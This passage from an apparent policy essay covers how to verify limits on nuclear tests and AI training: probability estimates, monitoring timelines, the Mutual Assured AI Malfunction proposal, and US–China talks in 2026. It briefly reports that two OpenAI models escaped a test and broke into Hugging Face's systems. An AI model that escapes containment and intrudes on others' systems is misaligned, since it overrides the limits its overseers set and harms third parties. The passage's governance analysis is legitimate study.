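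The share of innocent countries that show the indicator is usually the hardest figure to estimate, because agencies study the programmes they have caught much more closely than the countries that bought the same equipment for other purposes. The tubes Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war, for instance, suited rockets as well as centrifuges. If 20 per cent of innocent countries showed the indicator instead of 5, the 64 per cent would fall to 31.

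The estimated chance that a search would find a programme can also be too high. A government that knows how others are searching will hide its programme accordingly. If that cut the chance of finding it from 70 to 20 per cent, a search that found nothing would lower the probability that the programme exists only from 10 per cent to 8.

### Evidence that repeats itself

A second indicator as strong as the first would raise the probability from 64 to 97 per cent, but only if the two were independent. If the second is a news report about the same satellite image, the probability should stay at 64 per cent.

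Most cases fall in between. Suppose that the second indicator appears in 90 per cent of the real programmes that show the first, and in half of the innocent countries that show the first, because one civil project explains both. The second indicator then multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (90 ÷ 50), and the probability rises to 76 per cent. The analyst needs to know how common the second indicator is among innocent countries that already show the first, not among innocent countries in general.

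Analysts assessing a large AI data centre can easily count one fact several times. Cooling towers, a substation and rows of generators all indicate that the site uses a lot of power. Together they make the power estimate more reliable, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the owner is training a secret model.

A second search that finds nothing may also add no new evidence. If it were independent of the first, it would lower the figure from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. But if the first search could have missed the programme only because it was underground, photographing the same hillside again would leave the figure at 3 per cent. An informant or a check of electricity records would be more useful, even if either was less reliable than the satellite.

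### How sure a government needs to be

Whether 64 per cent is enough to justify a response depends on the response. It is worth making if:

probability × benefit if the programme is real > (1 − probability) × harm if the country is innocent

The table applies this rule to three responses. The values are invented, and the benefits are net of what each response would cost.

| Response | Benefit if the programme is real | Harm if the country is innocent | Worth making above |
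|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a visit | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Impose sanctions | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Bomb the site | 60 | 180 | 75% |

At 64 per cent, the rule supports a visit and sanctions but not bombing, while at 3 per cent it does not support even a visit. Another advantage of a visit is that it may settle the question before anyone does something irreversible.

A minister who put the harm of bombing an innocent country at 30 instead of 180 would bomb if the probability of guilt were above 33 per cent. She could accept all the analysts' numbers and still reach the opposite decision from a colleague who chose 180.

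### Three inspections or seven

The same problem arises when governments negotiate how closely to monitor each other. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors, where they might also have spied.

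Daley points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

The experts could have estimated how likely inspectors were to catch a secret test. Suppose the instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors choosing sites at random would catch at least one test 14 per cent of the time with three visits, and 31 per cent of the time with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But the experts could not have calculated whether a 14 per cent chance was enough to deter cheating, or whether a 31 per cent chance justified the risk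 of spying during four more visits.

Daley draws a general lesson from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which is that monitoring technology does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Evidence still limits the debate, since instruments have known detection limits and methods of cheating have costs. Within those limits, politicians choose how much risk to tolerate, and some exploit the remaining doubt.

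The dispute over "decoupling" is an example. A country can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. The effect is real, but a cheat would have to find suitable rock, dig the cavity unnoticed, and stop radioactive material from escaping. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught.

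Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, where some objections will expose real faults and others will serve only to block an agreement. He suggests testing each alleged loophole before the negotiations, using methods of cheating that both sides have agreed to examine. The testers would disclose their funding and publish their margins of error, and others would repeat the tests. If publishing the methods would teach people how to cheat, a panel that both sides trust could keep them secret and release the conclusions. This would help only if the two governments could agree on the panel.

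### What to settle before the first alarm

An agreement is easier to enforce if the parties decide in advance what size of violation matters, how likely the monitors should be to detect it, how long they may take, and what happens next. If the parties wait until there is an alarm, each government will know which answers would suit it.

| | Nuclear safeguards | A limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|
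| Size of violation | One significant quantity, such as 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | A training run above a set number of FLOP, with a rule for runs split between companies or countries |
| Chance of detection | 20, 50 or 90 per cent in the older inspection rules | Not agreed; it also needs an acceptable rate of false alarms |
| Delay allowed | One month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Not agreed; it should be shorter than the run |
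| Response | The IAEA's board can refer a country to the UN Security Council | Not agreed; it could begin with closer inspection |

For AI, Daley imagines a technical body, run jointly by the United States and China, that compares records of chip use with lists of chips. If the two did not match, the body could ask for access to a site. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, penalties would increase in steps, for example from extra inspections to the loss of trading privileges.

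The delay allowed has to leave time for the response to work:

time to detect + time to settle the dispute + time for the response to take effect < time left before the programme succeeds

Suppose each step takes 30 days, for a total of 90. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP, so the response would take effect 200 days before the run ended. The same cluster finishes a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, before the monitors notice it. A low limit therefore requires continuous monitoring and a penalty that can be imposed without long debate.

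Publishing a fixed limit lets a cheat see how much it can probably get away with. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping secret which sites they will check. They also need to review the limit as training methods improve.

### When doubt is a reason to attack

A government may attack a rival that has no weapons programme because it cannot be sure that none exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014) analyse this problem with a formal model in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons. Rivals that can see this decision can deter it by threatening war, and peace holds. When the decision is hard to see, a government may be tempted to build weapons in secret and present them as an accomplished fact. Its rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

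The earlier figures show how doubt can have this effect. Suppose a government will attack whenever it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 20 per cent. It carries out a search that would detect a real programme 70 per cent of the time, and the search finds nothing. That result prevents an attack only if the government had put the chance below 45 per cent beforehand. If the search would detect a real programme 95 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. Better monitoring therefore protects innocent countries as well as exposing guilty ones. If war looked so easy that the government would attack at 5 per cent, finding nothing in the less reliable search would protect only countries it had considered less than 15 per cent likely to be guilty.

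Transparency can keep the peace only when it is backed by a credible threat of force. North Korea's rivals had known about its plutonium programme for more than a decade when it tested a nuclear device in 2006, but a war in Korea would have been so destructive that they could not credibly threaten one. Doubt about a weapons programme is also seldom the only motive for war, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq had other motives too.

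On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of undeclared nuclear material. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The finding may have made the attack easier to justify, but it probably did not cause it, since Israel could not have prepared such a campaign overnight.

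The bombing also ended the inspections that had tracked Iran's uranium. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that losing these inspections makes another war more likely.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists want to use the threat of attack to keep the peace between AI powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

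Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a country that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If the country succeeds, it could dominate every other country, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Either outcome gives rivals good reason to stop the project. They could spoil its training runs with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Since such projects are fairly easy to disrupt, no government should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already in this position.

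But a government making this kind of threat has to know when to carry it out. It can recognise a nuclear attack, but there is no agreed sign that an AI company has begun a bid for dominance. METR had weeks of access inside Anthropic and still could not tell whether research was moving 1.3 times or three times as fast as before. If China had threatened to act once American progress doubled, it could not have told from METR's evidence whether to do so. Foreign agencies might learn more than METR by spying, or much less. A threshold low enough to be safe would cover ordinary commercial research, while a high one might be crossed too late for a government to respond.

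The nuclear comparison also fails on timing, because a country retaliates after a nuclear attack but must sabotage a project before it succeeds, on whatever evidence is available. Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars in this situation. A threat to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might not be believable, because carrying it out would be so dangerous.

A threat of milder sabotage is easier to believe, but the sabotage may achieve little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if they notice an attack quickly, they may lose only the work since the last copy, and their researchers would keep what they have learned. If a cyberattack were mistaken for an ordinary fault, it would not deter anyone, and the opposite mistake could start a crisis.

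Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They class defining thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects as "wicked problems", which have no clean technical solution. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. An imprecise threat can also deter, since a government may hold back if it merely suspects that sabotage would follow.

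The proposal is most convincing for a project that needs a huge cluster for many months, because rivals could find and damage the cluster. It is much less convincing for a sudden advance in methods, or for a hidden cluster small enough that searchers might miss it. It also still requires verification, because a threat tied to what happens inside data centres depends on some way of seeing inside them, and the same information would show an attacker where to aim.

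### What AI companies have asked for

Companies face a similar problem, since none wants to slow down without knowing that its rivals will too. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists signatories including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped word the statement.

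In the passage that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement does not call for a slowdown now. The signatories were worried that AI might soon improve itself faster than people could understand or control. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

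Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no technology for verifying AI agreements is mature and that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world are working on it. They propose a consortium of government, industry and charities to build and test it. They warn that without such technology, "pacing" could simply mean stopping.

They would also have the government set a threshold in advance for when automated AI research becomes too risky. If that threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving staff and chips from the riskiest research to safety work and to wider use of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they chose measures that would be useful even if the danger never appeared.

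Some pilot projects have begun. amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, describes a system it is building to tap the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recompute some of their work. It hopes such systems could prove, for example, that chips are only running models and not training them. amodo has a commercial interest in the field, and its system covers one rack, far short of a data centre with 100,000 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes both its failures and its successes.

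### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no way to check each other's work. They first held formal talks in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any proposed limit as a trap. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

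They made several further announcements in 2026.

| Month | What they announced | Who put it on record | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A formal dialogue on governing AI | China's foreign ministry | What it could decide |
| September | A meeting of the dialogue by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | The White House, in a fact sheet | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
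| November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | President Donald Trump, speaking to reporters | Their content, timing and application |
| November | Humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI | Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, on television | How anyone would monitor compliance |

The South China Morning Post (2026) reported Beijing's confirmation of the dialogue in May. The September fact sheet is the clearest written commitment, but it is an American document. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the fact sheet does not specify when either country would use the channel. Beijing made no immediate comment on the White House's account, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In mid-November, VOA (2026) cited a Reuters report that the channel was still not working and senior officials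 were contacting each other directly.

For the channel to work, both governments would have to require their own companies to report incidents, then agree on which reports to pass on, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A likely case is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. A warning about such a break-in could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not reveal a secret training run or how far a programme had got.

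The November summit in Shenzhen produced less in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi Jinping had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump spoke to reporters about the guardrails the day after meeting Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain.

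In early December the White House added to its accord with American AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to announce by 31 December how they will keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Such controls could help the companies notice the incidents that the channel with China is meant for.

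Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The enikos.gr article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a report by Politico, says that few people know what form the pact would take, and that Burnham will probably begin with private talks when Britain takes over the G20 presidency this month. He would need the support of Washington and Beijing.
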